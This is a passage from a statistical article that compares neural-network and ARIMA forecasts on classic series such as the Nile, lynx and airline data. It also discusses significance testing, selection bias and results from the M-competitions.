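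Whatever the cause, beating this ARIMA model means little. A properly run ARIMA(0,1,1) is the exponential smoothing row, with an MSE of 18,008. (Its weight comes from variances estimated on all 100 years, which gives it a small advantage.)

### Is the network's lead real?

The best network also beats exponential smoothing by a wide margin. Its MSE is lower than the 17,660 that the best constant forecast, 878, would have achieved with hindsight. The network has eight lags, four hidden units and 42 parameters, one of which sets the shape of the curve. Using eight lags leaves 80 training cases, fewer than two per parameter.

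Luck is one explanation, and it is possible to estimate how much luck the network would have needed. Suppose that the flows since 1899 are independent draws around a fixed mean with a standard deviation of 127. If a network's forecasts differ from the mean by dₜ and the flows differ from it by eₜ, the network reduces the total squared error by

Σ (2eₜdₜ − dₜ²)

If D² denotes Σ dₜ², this reduction has an average of −D² and a standard deviation of 2 × 127 × D. The network's total is 65,406 below that of the constant 844. For any D, a reduction of that size is at least √65,406 / 127, or about two, standard deviations above the average. A single network therefore has at most about a 2 per cent chance of doing so well. Trying nine networks raises that chance, though not ninefold, because their forecasts are probably similar.

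The training error is more suspicious. The network's MSE on the training years is 11,839, well below the noise variance in either version of the local level model. If those models are right, the network has fitted some of the noise. When a model is fitted by least squares, its error on new data is normally above the noise variance by about as much as its training error is below it. With a noise variance of 16,136, the expected test MSE would be about 20,400, but the network's test MSE is 13,341.

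So either the flows contain a pattern that the linear models miss, or the test years influenced the network's training. The second is plausible because here, as on the deaths series, Gomes and Ludermir may have used test years to decide when to stop training. Training would then have tended to stop when the forecasts for 1959–1970 were most accurate. Rerunning the network with a stopping rule based on years before 1959 would show which explanation is right.

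Their table is also weak evidence for their paper's main claim, that the extra training stage helps. For the three networks without that stage, dividing the sum of squared training errors by the MSE gives 86 cases. Eight lags would leave 80, so these networks apparently had two. The six networks with the extra stage had eight lags, so the improvement could come from the additional lags. The model labelled AR(4) also has 86 cases, which fits an AR(2). R Documentation notes that R's automatic routine selects two lags for the full series.

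The results also do not clearly favour the new activation function. The best network's total squared error is 160,088, compared with 160,748 for one of the versions with a fixed curve, and Gomes and Ludermir's test gives a p-value of 0.07 for the difference.

### How a break misleads each kind of model

An autoregression trained on 1871–1958, which spans the break, pulls its forecasts towards an average of 925, although the flow after the break averaged 844. With one lag and a weight of 0.5, its forecasts after the break would be about 40 too high on average. The estimated weight is also too large, because the break makes the flows look more persistent than they are.

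Exponential smoothing has no fixed average to return to, so it does adjust, but slowly. Five years after a drop of 248, its forecasts are still about 52 too high. For 1899 to 1902 it would have forecast 1,133, 1,037, 985 and 955, and the actual flows were 774, 840, 874 and 694. Once it has adjusted, it responds too strongly to new errors, because the break inflated its estimate of how much the level moves. It keeps changing its forecast by 27 per cent of every error, most of which is noise.

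A network can in principle do better, because an S-shaped curve can act as a switch between two levels. One lag doesn't reliably show which level applies, since the noise has a standard deviation of 127 and the levels are only 248 apart. The average of eight lags is much more reliable, with noise of about 45, which could give an eight-lag network an advantage over a two-lag one. But the eight-lag network can learn the transition only from the forecasts for 1899 to 1906, whose inputs include years before the break. If the series fell to a third level, say 600, the inputs would also be outside the network's training range, and its forecasts might not fall far enough.

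The usual remedy is to include the break in the model. Commandeur and colleagues do this with a variable that is 0 before the break and 1 from then on, and a network can take the same variable as an input. Alternatively, the analyst can discard the years before 1899. For a network with eight lags, that leaves 52 training cases, only 10 more than the network's 42 parameters.

Both remedies require knowing that a break has occurred, which is hard to tell at the time. Exponential smoothing would have missed the 1899 flow by 359, but it would also have missed by 400 in 1913, when the flow was 456, and by 369 in 1916, when it was 1,120. Neither of those later years began a lasting change.

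### TaylorNet

Later work on new networks sometimes leaves out the linear model. Mau and Moon (2024), in *Incorporating Taylor Series and Recursive Structure in Neural Networks*, tested a design called TaylorNet on 18 series, including the Nile, lynx, airline passengers and monthly sunspots. They compared it with a standard network, a network that adds its output to the last observed value, and an LSTM. They did not include an ARIMA model, so their results can't show whether any of these networks is worth using on the Nile.

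TaylorNet borrows an idea from calculus, where a Taylor series approximates a curve from its current value, its slope and the rate at which the slope changes. The second-order version forecasts

ŷₜ = yₜ₋₁ + N₁ + ½N₂

where N₁ and N₂ are two outputs of the same network, meant to estimate the slope and its rate of change. Each output is a constant plus a weighted sum of the same hidden units, so N₁ + ½N₂ is too. The formula can therefore produce exactly the same forecasts as a network with one output added to the last value, which is the second of Mau and Moon's comparison networks. Any difference in accuracy must come from how training finds the weights. In their results, the second-order TaylorNet has the best average rank over the 18 series, but it and that comparison network are about equal on another summary measure, the median percentage gap from the best model.

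A recursive version divides each time step into smaller ones and feeds the intermediate results back into the network. This does change the formula, and Mau and Moon report further improvements from it.

Their networks have 128 hidden units and between 3 and 13 lags. Even with three lags, a one-output network of this size has 641 weights, more than six for each flow in the Nile series. Starting from last year's flow is also a poor choice for these data. If the network's output were zero, it would repeat last year's flow, which is the least accurate forecast in the table above. The network therefore has to learn to cancel most of the previous year's deviation from the average.

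### Annual, ten-day and daily flows

Researchers have also tested networks on ten-day and daily flows of the Nile. These series give a network much more to learn, because the river rises and falls with a yearly flood and its flow today is usually close to its flow yesterday. They also provide more examples, since a century of ten-day flows contains about 3,600 values instead of 100. Adding up each year's flow removes both the flood cycle and the day-to-day persistence, so a network's success on daily flows is no reason to expect it to forecast the annual series well.

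## What the five series have in common and where they differ

The table below lists the main contests on the five series. A linear model counts as adequate if it had suitable lags and, where this can be checked, forecast better than repeating past values. The network won all five contests in which the linear model was inadequate or doubtful. Of the other seven, the linear model won four, the network won two, and one depended on how far ahead the models had to forecast.

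| Series and length | Study | Test points | Linear model | Network | Lower test MSE | Linear model adequate? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths, 72 | Adhikari and Agrawal | 12 | Seasonal ARIMA | 12 lags, 4 hidden units | ARIMA | Yes |
| Deaths, 72 | Gomes and Ludermir | 12 | ARIMA(4,0,3) | 3 lags, 3 units | Network | No, worse than a constant |
| Airline, 144 | Faraway and Chatfield | 12 | Seasonal ARIMA | NN(1, 12, 13; 1), the BIC's choice | Network for the whole year, ARIMA one month ahead | Yes |
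| Airline, 144 | Faraway and Chatfield | 18 | Seasonal ARIMA | NN(1, 12, 13; 1) | ARIMA | Yes |
| Airline, 144 | Gomes and Ludermir | 12 | ARIMA(4,0,2) | 5 lags, 2 units | Network | No, worse than seasonal naive |
| Lynx, 114 | Kajitani and colleagues | 14 | AR(2) | NN(1, 2; 2) | Network | Yes |
| Lynx, 114 | Adhikari and Agrawal | 14 | AR(12) | 7 lags, 5 units | AR(12) | Yes, but with two published errors |
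| Lynx, 114 | Gomes and Ludermir | 12 | ARIMA(4,0,4) | 4 lags, 4 units | Network | No, worse than naive |
| Sunspots, 288 | Adhikari and Agrawal | 67 | AR(9) | 4 lags, 4 units | Network | Doubtful, worse than Yule's two lags |
| Sunspots, 288 | Zhang | 67 | AR(9) | 4 lags, 4 units | AR(9) | Yes |
| Sunspots, 301 | Medeiros and Teräsvirta | 21 | Autoregression | 4 lags, 2 units | Network | Yes |
| Nile, 100 | Gomes and Ludermir | 12 | ARIMA(3,0,2) | 8 lags, 4 units | Network | No, worse than a constant |

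### What each kind of series offers a network

The deaths and airline series are mainly seasonal, and a linear formula can reproduce the seasonal pattern from the value twelve months earlier. A plain linear regression did well on the airline data, which showed that a network with the same lags has very little left to learn.

The lynx and sunspot cycles rise at a different speed than they fall, so a network has room to improve on a linear model. Faraway and Chatfield also fitted a generalized additive model to the sunspots. Its curves looked like two straight lines joined at a bend, whereas those for the airline data had been nearly straight. They thought the sunspots might need a threshold model rather than a network. Still, when forecasting one year ahead, the network in Medeiros and Teräsvirta's study had an MSE 53 per cent below the linear model's, and the network that Kajitani and colleagues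 chose for the lynx did 28 per cent better than an AR(2).

Comparing a network with a poor linear model can exaggerate such gains. Faraway and Chatfield criticised a 1996 sunspot study by Park, Murray and Chen for using an AR(2) from the 1970 edition of Box and Jenkins's textbook as the comparison. According to the 1994 edition, an AR(2) almost certainly does not fit the series adequately. On the usual 67 test years, the MSE of Yule's two-lag equation is a third higher than the lower of the two published MSEs for the AR(9).

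The Nile series is mostly noise around a level that dropped once, so a network can improve the forecast only by identifying which level applies. A network's success on sunspots is therefore not a reason to use one for river flows or passenger numbers.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

Most of these contests share a more basic problem, which is that they judge the models on only 12 to 14 values. The economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the standard test for whether a difference in accuracy could be due to chance in 1995. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, explain the test and examine how it performs on short test sets. For n forecasts, each made h periods ahead, it works as follows:

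1. For each period, subtract one model's squared error from the other's, dₜ = e₁ₜ² − e₂ₜ². (Absolute errors work too.)
2. Average these differences to get d̄. If the models are equally accurate, the true average is zero.
3. Estimate how much the differences vary. Forecasts made h periods ahead can share surprises with their neighbours, so the estimate includes covariances between nearby differences: ω̂² = γ̂₀ + 2(γ̂₁ + … + γ̂ₕ₋₁). Here γ̂ⱼ is the covariance between differences j periods apart, and γ̂₀ is their variance.
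4. Calculate DM = √n × d̄ / ω̂ and compare it with the normal distribution. A value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5 per cent level.

With few forecasts, this version finds significant differences too often. In 1997 David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold proposed two corrections. One replaces √n with

√(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n)

to allow for bias in the variance estimate. The other replaces the normal distribution with Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which requires a larger value for significance.

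For one-step forecasts, h is 1 and the corrected statistic simplifies to the paired t-statistic, d̄ / (s/√n), where s is the ordinary standard deviation of the differences. With 14 independent periods the statistic must exceed 2.160, so d̄ must be at least 2.160/√14, or 0.58, standard deviations from zero. With 12 periods it must be at least 2.201/√12, or 0.64, standard deviations from zero.

On the lynx series from 1921 to 1934, for example, Moran's equation has an MSE of 0.016, and repeating last year's count has an MSE of 0.069. The 14 differences in squared error have a mean of 0.052 and a standard deviation of 0.071, a ratio of 0.74. This gives a t of 2.75 and a p-value of about 0.02, so the difference is significant. But the naive forecast's MSE is more than four times as large, and few comparisons between networks and adequate linear models have found a gap near that size.

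### How large a gap the test can find

The threshold of 0.58 is easier to interpret as a ratio of MSEs. Suppose both models' errors follow normal distributions with a mean of zero, variances σ₁² and σ₂², and a correlation of ρ. The squared errors then differ by σ₁² − σ₂² on average, and the variance of the difference is

2(σ₁⁴ + σ₂⁴ − 2ρ²σ₁²σ₂²)

Two models usually make large errors on the same unexpected values, so ρ tends to be positive, which makes a difference in accuracy easier to detect. The table shows the ratio of the worse model's true MSE to the better model's at which the average difference equals the threshold. At that ratio, the test has only about a 50% chance of detecting the difference.

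| Test periods | Threshold in standard deviations | Ratio if ρ = 0 | Ratio if ρ = 0.7 | Ratio if ρ = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 0.64 | 10.3 | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| 14 | 0.58 | 5.8 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| 21 | 0.46 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 67 | 0.24 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

(Pitman's test, which relies on normal errors, is more sensitive, but for the lynx it still needs a ratio of about 2.4 if ρ is 0.7.)

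On the lynx series, the AR(2)'s MSE was 1.4 times the network's. If that were the true ratio and ρ were 0.7, researchers would need more than 80 test years for an even chance of a significant result. Networks beat an adequate linear model twice, but only the win in Medeiros and Teräsvirta's study, with a ratio of 2.1 over 21 years, is large enough to have a reasonable chance of being significant.

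Simulations by Harvey and colleagues show the same lack of power, even at a more lenient 10 per cent significance level. With 16 independent one-step forecasts, the test detected a sevenfold difference in MSE 82 per cent of the time. With 64 forecasts, it detected a twofold difference 70 per cent of the time. *Non-nested Model Selection/Validation* likewise concludes that the 5 to 20 periods typical of past studies are far too few to detect a 20 to 30 per cent reduction in MSE.

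A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that two models are equally good. Someone who needs a forecast for next year can still sensibly choose the model with the lower error, but a lower error alone is not enough to support a researcher's claim that one method is better.

The problem is worse at longer horizons, where the variance estimate in step 3 can be negative, making the statistic impossible to calculate. In the simulations this happened about 20 per cent of the time with 16 forecasts made six periods ahead, and over 40 per cent of the time with eight such forecasts. For these cases Harvey and colleagues recommend a newer version of the test, by Laura Coroneo and Fabrizio Iacone, in which the variance estimate can't be negative.

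No version of this test works for the whole-year forecasts of deaths and passengers. The twelve forecasts for each series start from one date and have different horizons, and a single surprise, such as the rise in deaths in late 1978, can push most of the errors in the same direction. The test would fail even with twelve forecasts each made twelve months ahead, because the correction factor and the variance estimate are exactly zero when n and h both equal 12.

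Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show that the test can also lose power when the gap in accuracy between the models changes over time, for example if a network forecasts better only when the lynx population collapses.

### What repeated random starts measure

Gomes and Ludermir had only twelve test values per series, but they found many significant differences because their t-tests, as on the deaths series, compare random starts rather than test periods.

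On the Nile, the total squared error of their best network averaged 160,088, with a standard deviation of 1,960 across starts. The same design with the logistic curve averaged 183,932, with a standard deviation of 2,860. The t-statistic is therefore

(183,932 − 160,088) / √((1,960² + 2,860²)/100) ≈ 69

With 400 starts it would be about 138, with no new years of data. Yet the gap between the two networks is less than a quarter of a constant forecast's squared error for 1964 alone. Another year as unusual as 1964 could easily reverse the ranking.

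Repeated starts can show how much the result of one training run depends on luck, but here they understate it because each of the 100 values is an average over ten runs of the global search. The t-tests compare networks only with each other, so they provide no evidence about whether a network beats ARIMA.

### Choosing the winner after the test

Reporting only the best of several equally good networks understates their typical error. If the test errors of 13 such networks varied independently along a bell curve, the lowest would on average be 1.7 standard deviations below the mean. With 50 networks it would be 2.2. Networks tested on the same data make similar errors, so the real bias is smaller, but it always favours the method tried in more versions, which in these comparisons is nearly always the network. For example, Kajitani and colleagues got lower lynx errors by choosing networks based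 on their performance in the test years.

It is harder for a useless model to win on new data than on its training data, as Hansen and Timmermann (2015), in *Comment*, demonstrate. If k predictors have no real effect, adding them reduces the sum of squared errors on the training data by k times the error variance on average. On new data of the same size, it raises the sum by the same amount. (The total gap of 2k is the reason for the penalty in the AIC.)

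In the simulation, a researcher tries every combination of four useless predictors and keeps the best. With 25 predictors to choose from, the best combination beats the true model by a seemingly significant margin more than 70 per cent of the time on the training data. On new data, the researcher has to try 4,845 combinations to have a 5 per cent chance of finding one that beats the true model by such a margin.

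This is a good argument for using a test set, but Hansen and Timmermann call such tests "no panacea". They had earlier found that choosing where to split a series after seeing the results can more than quadruple a 5 per cent false positive rate. Researchers have tested lynx models on the last 12, 14, 34 and 44 years of the lynx series. On the airline data, moving the start of the test by six months changed the result from a near-tie to a clear win for ARIMA.

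### Old test sets and published wins

A researcher who tries only one network may still benefit from what others learned from the test data. Suhartono and colleagues gave their airline networks lags 1, 12 and 13 because those lags had done well in the 1998 study, which tested its networks on data from 1960. They tested their own networks on 1959 and 1960. Linear models benefit too. Moran chose two lags for the lynx after seeing the whole series, including the 14 years that later became the standard test.

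Ten papers that use the same 14 lynx years do not provide ten independent pieces of evidence. If 1929 happens to suit one kind of model, it will help that kind in all ten papers.

Publication bias can make networks look more accurate than linear models when they are not. Suppose a network and a linear model are equally accurate, their errors have a correlation of 0.7, and researchers publish only the network's wins. With 14 test periods, the network's MSE in the average published win would be lower than the linear model's by about 30 per cent of the true MSE. That is about as large as the network's lead over the AR(2) on the lynx series. The published results on these five series are less one-sided, since they include several wins for linear models, but nobody knows how many unsuccessful networks researchers left out.

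### Remedies and their limits

The most useful remedy is to forecast from many dates instead of one, a method called rolling-origin evaluation. For the lynx, an analyst could fit both models to the counts up to 1880 and forecast 1881, then add the true 1881 count, refit and forecast 1882. Continuing to 1934 gives 54 one-year forecasts, which lowers the threshold from 0.58 standard deviations to 0.27. The test period then also includes the collapse of 1917.

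The first models would have only 60 values to learn from, though, which makes it hard to fit a network with dozens of weights. Rolling origins also help less at long horizons. If the deaths forecasts start after 48 months, there are 24 one-month-ahead forecasts but only 13 twelve-month-ahead forecasts, which overlap heavily. Harvey and colleagues based one simulation on a study of euro-area inflation with 21 rolling forecasts, each made twelve quarters ahead. In that simulation, the usual variance estimate was negative about a third of the time.

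A separate validation set also lets researchers choose a network without using the test data, but these series are so short that a large validation set leaves too little data for training. With a small one, such as 12 months, the choice between similar networks is mostly luck.

Fixed rules, such as always choosing the network with the lowest BIC, prevent researchers from picking a winner after seeing the results, but they can't ensure that the chosen network will forecast well. On the airline data, the same network had the lowest BIC for both test periods, but its long-range forecasts were good in the first and poor in the second.

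Naive and seasonal naive forecasts take almost no effort to add, and comparing against them would have shown immediately that the linear models for deaths, airline passengers and lynx were faulty. The benchmark has to suit the series, however. The faulty ARIMA model for the Nile beat a forecast that repeated last year's flow, and only a comparison with a constant forecast reveals the problem.

Hansen and Timmermann also advise reporting errors on both the training and the test data, because when a model fits the past badly but forecasts well, the good forecasts may just be luck. Comparing the two errors for the lynx models shows that the usual test years were easy to forecast.

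### What a small case study can show

Faraway and Chatfield argued that a network's success might depend on the type of data, the analyst's skill in choosing a network, and the numerical methods used to fit it. Competitions over many series are a good way to study the effect of data type, but case studies are better for the other two factors because the analyst can investigate each failure.

In a competition, the scaling problems and oversized networks in the airline study would have appeared only as large errors. The study used free, public software so that its difficulties would resemble those of a statistician trying networks for the first time.

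A case study can also show that a comparison was unfair, as with the linear models without lag 12 that were fitted to the deaths series. An average over thousands of series could easily hide such a mistake.

Faraway and Chatfield accepted that we can learn little from a case study about how well networks forecast in general. They had analysed only one other series, a shorter record of sales, on which the networks did even worse. To judge general performance, they turned to other researchers' comparisons over many series.

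## What larger collections of series show

Averaging over many series removes much of the luck that decides a test on twelve months or fourteen years. With 1,000 independent series, an average difference of about 0.06 standard deviations is statistically significant, compared with 0.58 for the 14 lynx years. Economic series are not independent, since one recession can spoil hundreds of forecasts, but a large collection is still far more informative than a single series.

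In the largest comparisons, networks fitted to one series at a time have usually been less accurate than ARIMA models. Networks trained on many series at once have done better, and in a 2026 comparison one of them had errors 3 to 9 per cent lower than ARIMA's.

### Opposite results in 1996

Early comparisons drew on the M-competition, a contest between forecasting methods that Spyros Makridakis organised and published in 1982. In *Neural Network Models for Time Series Forecasts*, Hill, O'Connor and Remus (1996) used 111 of its series to compare neural networks with Box–Jenkins models, two kinds of exponential smoothing, human judgement, a combination of methods and a naive forecast. They scored 1,451 forecasts by absolute percentage error. The networks were significantly more accurate than the other methods on monthly and quarterly series and about as accurate on annual ones. They did particularly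 well on series with sudden jumps.

Zhao (2009), in *Neural Networks In Business Time Series Forecasting*, repeated the experiment and found the same pattern but a much smaller improvement. One problem was the rule for when to stop training. The original paper did not describe it fully enough to copy, and its results varied a lot from run to run.

Hill and colleagues' study also used the ARIMA forecasts that experts had made for the 1982 competition, and ARIMA modelling has improved since then. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018), in *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, report an ARIMA error on monthly data of 17.9 per cent in the 1982 competition and 11.3 per cent in their own study. They attribute the drop mainly to automatic model selection by the AIC, but the two figures come from different series, so some of the drop may not be due to the method.

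Callen and colleagues (1996) got a much less favourable result for networks in *Neural network forecasting of quarterly accounting earnings*. They compared a network's forecasts of quarterly earnings for 296 companies on the New York Stock Exchange with those of three linear models from accounting research. The network's errors were significantly larger than those of the Brown–Rozeff and Griffin–Watts models, but significantly smaller than those of the Foster model.

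All three linear models use the change from the same quarter a year earlier. The Griffin–Watts model, which is the airline model with period 4, and the Brown–Rozeff model also have a seasonal error term. The network beat only Foster's model, which lacks one. Callen and colleagues concluded that neural networks do not necessarily outperform linear models, even on data that are financial, seasonal and nonlinear.

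### The M3 and NN3 competitions

The M3 competition, published in 2000, had 3,003 yearly, quarterly and monthly series, mostly from business and economics. Its main error measure was the "symmetric" version of MAPE (sMAPE). One automated network took part, and its sMAPE averaged 14.1 per cent over all horizons, against 14.0 for Box–Jenkins. The network was slightly better one period ahead (9.0 against 9.2) and worse six periods ahead (15.5 against 14.8).

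Both were less accurate than the Theta method, which scored 13.0 and is equivalent to exponential smoothing with a steady upward or downward drift. They were more accurate than Naive 2, which scored 15.5. Naive 2 removes any seasonal pattern, repeats the last value and puts the pattern back.

A single network was hardly a fair sample of what networks could do, so Crone, Hibon and Nikolopoulos ran a follow-up competition called NN3, reported in *Advances in forecasting with neural networks* (2011). They chose 111 monthly M3 series, with a smaller set of 11, to include long and short series, with and without seasonal patterns. According to Makridakis and colleagues, the results covered 11 statistical methods and 22 networks and related methods, and none of the 22 beat Theta.

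The comparison with ARIMA depends on the measure. The best network entry had an sMAPE of 15.2 per cent, against 16.0 for Autobox, a program that selects Box–Jenkins models automatically. But Autobox had a lower MASE than every network that Makridakis and colleagues list, with 1.18 against 1.25 for that same entry. Thielbar and Dickey describe NN3 as a competition in which standard methods such as ARIMA still outperformed networks.

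### Eighteen methods on 1,045 monthly series

Makridakis and colleagues then compared eight statistical methods with ten machine-learning methods on 1,045 monthly M3 series, holding back the last 18 months of each series for testing. The table shows the statistical methods most relevant here and the two best networks. The Bayesian network starts from an assumed probability distribution for its weights, which discourages extreme values.

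| Method | sMAPE, 1 month ahead | MASE, 1 month ahead | sMAPE, 1–18 months | MASE, 1–18 months | Computing time (naive = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theta | 7.23% | 0.48 | 10.89% | 0.90 | 1.7 |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 7.12% | 0.47 | 11.26% | 0.92 | 57 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 7.19% | 0.47 | 11.28% | 0.89 | 74 |
| Bayesian network | 8.17% | 0.53 | 12.09% | 0.93 | 142 |
| Feed-forward network | 8.39% | 0.55 | 12.29% | 0.96 | 246 |
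| Naive 2 | 8.58% | 0.56 | 12.77% | 1.05 | 1.5 |

ARIMA beats both networks in every column, including computing time. By MASE over 18 months, though, the Bayesian network is only 4 per cent behind ARIMA and slightly ahead of one of the simpler smoothing methods in the study.

The feed-forward network fits its training data better than ARIMA but forecasts worse, which is the usual sign of overfitting. It uses up to five lags, and its number of hidden units is one more than twice the number of lags. With five lags, it has 11 hidden units and 78 weights, while the shortest series have only 81 values.

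Makridakis and colleagues tried ten ways of preparing the data, such as taking logarithms or removing the trend, and judged them by how well the feed-forward network forecast the test months, which favoured networks. Even so, the network's lowest sMAPE was 7.96 per cent, well above ARIMA's 7.19.

Removing the seasonal pattern helped the network most, cutting its sMAPE from 9.15 to 8.16 per cent. *Time series forecasting using neural networks* (1999) reports the same effect on the seasonal series among 68 monthly ones from the M-competition. The networks in the 2018 study did not have lag 12 as an input, so if the seasonal pattern had been left in, they would have had the same disadvantage as the three-lag networks for accidental deaths.

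They also tried three ways of forecasting 18 months ahead. Feeding the network's forecasts back in as inputs gave an average sMAPE of 12.29 per cent. Training a separate network for each horizon gave 12.77 per cent and took 16 times as long. A single network with 18 outputs had the highest error, at 13.49 per cent.

The study is less informative about recurrent networks, which carry information forward from one period to the next. The simple recurrent network did poorly, with a one-month sMAPE of 9.48 per cent. But Makridakis and colleagues gave all its units a linear response, so it could not model nonlinear patterns. Its result provides no evidence about whether a nonlinear recurrent network would have done better.

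### Does the ranking depend on length?

Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2019), in *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting*, argued that the M3 series were simply too short for machine learning. They collected 90 series with at least 1,000 observations, from fields such as physics, health care and economics, and cut each to exactly 1,000. They then measured how the ranking of ten methods changed as the training data grew:

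1. Train every method on the first 18 values of a series and forecast the 19th.
2. Rank the methods by their error, and average the ranks over the 90 series.
3. Add the true 19th value to the training data, forecast the 20th, and continue to the end.

The same 90 series appear at every length, so this design separates the effect of length from that of subject matter. Statistical methods ranked ahead with up to 144 training values, the maximum in the M3 data. Machine-learning methods overtook them at some greater length. Cerqueira and colleagues do not give the exact length, and their curves could not show it precisely because they smoothed the ranks over 50 observations.

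Four of the five classic series have 144 values or fewer, within the range where the statistical methods led. A monthly series takes 83 years to reach 1,000 values.

The advantage was small even on long series, and it did not extend to long horizons. For forecasts one step ahead, a machine-learning method that builds if-then rules, each with its own linear formula, had the best average rank across all training lengths, at 5.11. ARIMA came second with 5.26. If all ten methods had been equally good, each would have averaged 5.5. When Cerqueira and colleagues forecast 18 steps ahead, machine learning caught up but never did clearly better, and ARIMA had the best average rank (4.77, against 4.95 for the rule-based method).

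None of their five machine-learning methods was a neural network, so the crossing may come earlier or later for networks. One of the five was a linear regression on ten lags with a penalty on large weights, which is an autoregression. It came third at 18 steps. Januschowski, Callot and colleagues (2019), in *On the classification of ML and statistical forecasting methods*, call the division between machine-learning and statistical methods probably "tribal". This example supports them, because it shows that a method classed as machine learning can do well without being nonlinear.

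Computing times also differed from those in the 2018 study. ARIMA was the slowest of the ten methods because the software searched for a good model every time it refitted. The search was less thorough for the machine-learning methods.

### A collection of similar series

Other things matter besides the length of a series. In *The Accuracy of a Procedural Approach to Specifying Feedforward Neural Networks*, Fildes and Liao (2003) had only 71 months of data for each of their 261 series, yet their networks beat ARIMA easily. The data are counts of special telephone circuits in service. The series have no seasonal pattern, mostly trend downwards, and contain many outliers. Fildes and Liao forecast the next 18 months from each of five starting dates.

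| Method | Average MAPE, 1–18 months ahead |
| --- | --- |
| Robust Trend | 6.2% |
| Network | 6.2% |
| Exponential smoothing with a trend | 8.1% |
| ARIMA | 11.4% |

Fildes and Liao fitted a separate network to each series. Each network's inputs were up to three recent monthly changes and the median change so far. They chose its size, starting weights and training speed on validation data by a fixed procedure, which avoids reporting the best of many networks after the test.

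Two things weaken the result as evidence that nonlinear models forecast better. The networks had an advantage on MAPE because Fildes and Liao also used MAPE to choose between them. When they chose by MSE instead, the networks' forecasts became substantially worse. Robust Trend, a linear method, also matched the network on MAPE, although the network did better on some other measures.

Robust Trend relies on the median monthly change, which outliers barely affect. Grambsch and Stahel designed it specifically for these telephone data. They had in effect used the whole collection to learn what kind of rule would suit each series, while an ARIMA model for one series was fitted to that series alone.

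### Training one network on many series

A network can learn from a whole collection automatically. The usual approach in the studies above was to fit a separate set of weights, wᵢ, to each series i by minimising

Σₜ (yᵢ,ₜ − f(past values of series i; wᵢ))²

Training across series uses one set of weights, w, for all of them:

Σᵢ Σₜ (zᵢ,ₜ − f(past values of series i; w))²

Here z is the series after scaling, for example by dividing it by its recent level. Without scaling, series with large numbers would dominate the sum, and rises from 100 to 110 and from 5,000 to 5,500 would enter the network as different patterns, although both are rises of 10%.

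The gain in data is enormous. The M4 competition, the 2018 successor to M3, had 100,000 series, of which 48,000 were monthly. The monthly series average about 216 values, or roughly 10 million in total. A shared network with 100,000 weights would have about 100 values per weight. The network with 61 weights described earlier for the accidental deaths series had fewer than one. (The M4 series are not independent, so 10 million values contain less information than the number suggests.)

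A network trained on many series can learn patterns that it couldn't learn from a single short one, such as how often a steep trend continues for another 18 months. However, it gives the same forecast for two series with the same scaled history, even if one counts lynx and the other counts passengers. Sharing one network across series therefore works best when similar histories tend to have similar futures, or when the network receives enough past values to distinguish different kinds of series.

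Slawek Smyl won M4 with a compromise between shared and separate fitting. Each series keeps its own exponential smoothing equations, which estimate its level and seasonal pattern. The method divides the data by both, and a recurrent network trained across many series forecasts what is left. For h periods ahead, the forecast is

ŷₜ₊ₕ = level at time t × seasonal factor for t + h × network output for h

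Training fits the smoothing equations and the network together. It estimates the thousands of network weights from the whole collection, so it has to estimate only a few numbers from each short series.

In 2019 Boris Oreshkin and colleagues showed with N-BEATS, a chain of small networks, that the smoothing equations were unnecessary. The first network takes a stretch of past values and produces a forecast and a reconstruction of the part of the past it can account for. The method subtracts the reconstruction from the input and passes the remainder to the next network, which does the same. The final forecast is the sum of the networks' forecasts. Oreshkin and colleagues averaged 180 such models and reported an error on the M4 data about 3 per cent below Smyl's. The M4 test values were public by then, so N-BEATS, unlike Smyl's method, was not tested blind.

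Results on the older M3 data changed too. In *Statistical, machine learning and deep learning forecasting methods*, Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2023) found that combinations of larger, more modern networks beat most standard methods, especially on monthly series and at long horizons, though the networks took far more computing time.

These networks are trained on thousands of series, while each ARIMA model is fitted to only one, so a network's win over ARIMA may not be due to its nonlinearity. A better test of whether nonlinearity helps would compare the network with a linear autoregression fitted to the same collection.

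### The M4 series in 2026

*Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (Häußer, 2026) compared both kinds of network with ARIMA models on 2,400 monthly and 1,200 quarterly M4 series, none longer than 20 years. For each series, the ARIMA software searched seasonal and non-seasonal models and kept the one with the lowest AICc, so this comparison avoids the faults of the ARIMA models without lag 12.

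Häußer was mainly interested in echo state networks, which avoid most of the difficulty of training. In the version he chose, a list of hidden values, xₜ, changes over time according to

xₜ = tanh(a yₜ₋₁ + W xₜ₋₁)

where tanh is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1. The program draws the weights in a and W at random and never trains them. W feeds the previous hidden values back in, which gives the network a memory of earlier data although its only direct input is lag 1. The forecast is a constant plus a weighted sum of the hidden values, and these last weights are the only ones the program estimates. It does so by least squares with a penalty on large weights, which has a single solution, so there are no local minima.

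The table compares forecasts up to 18 months or 8 quarters ahead. Häußer used the published M4 forecasts for Smyl's method and for the two networks fitted to single series, so he has no computing times for them.

| Method | Monthly MASE | Monthly sMAPE | Quarterly MASE | Quarterly sMAPE | Seconds per monthly series |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smyl's method, trained across series | 0.870 | 15.7% | 1.097 | 10.5% | |
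| Automatic ARIMA | 0.897 | 17.3% | 1.139 | 10.9% | 0.41 |
| Echo state network | 0.898 | 17.5% | 1.111 | 11.0% | 0.36 |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 0.905 | 17.3% | 1.121 | 10.7% | 0.28 |
| Theta | 0.911 | 16.6% | 1.171 | 10.9% | 0.04 |
| Naive 2 | 0.999 | 18.6% | 1.286 | 11.5% | 0.03 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.195 | 20.6% | 1.522 | 13.2% | 0.03 |
| Recurrent network, one per series | 1.514 | 32.0% | 1.995 | 17.6% | |
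| Feed-forward network, one per series | 1.544 | 30.8% | 1.935 | 17.5% | |

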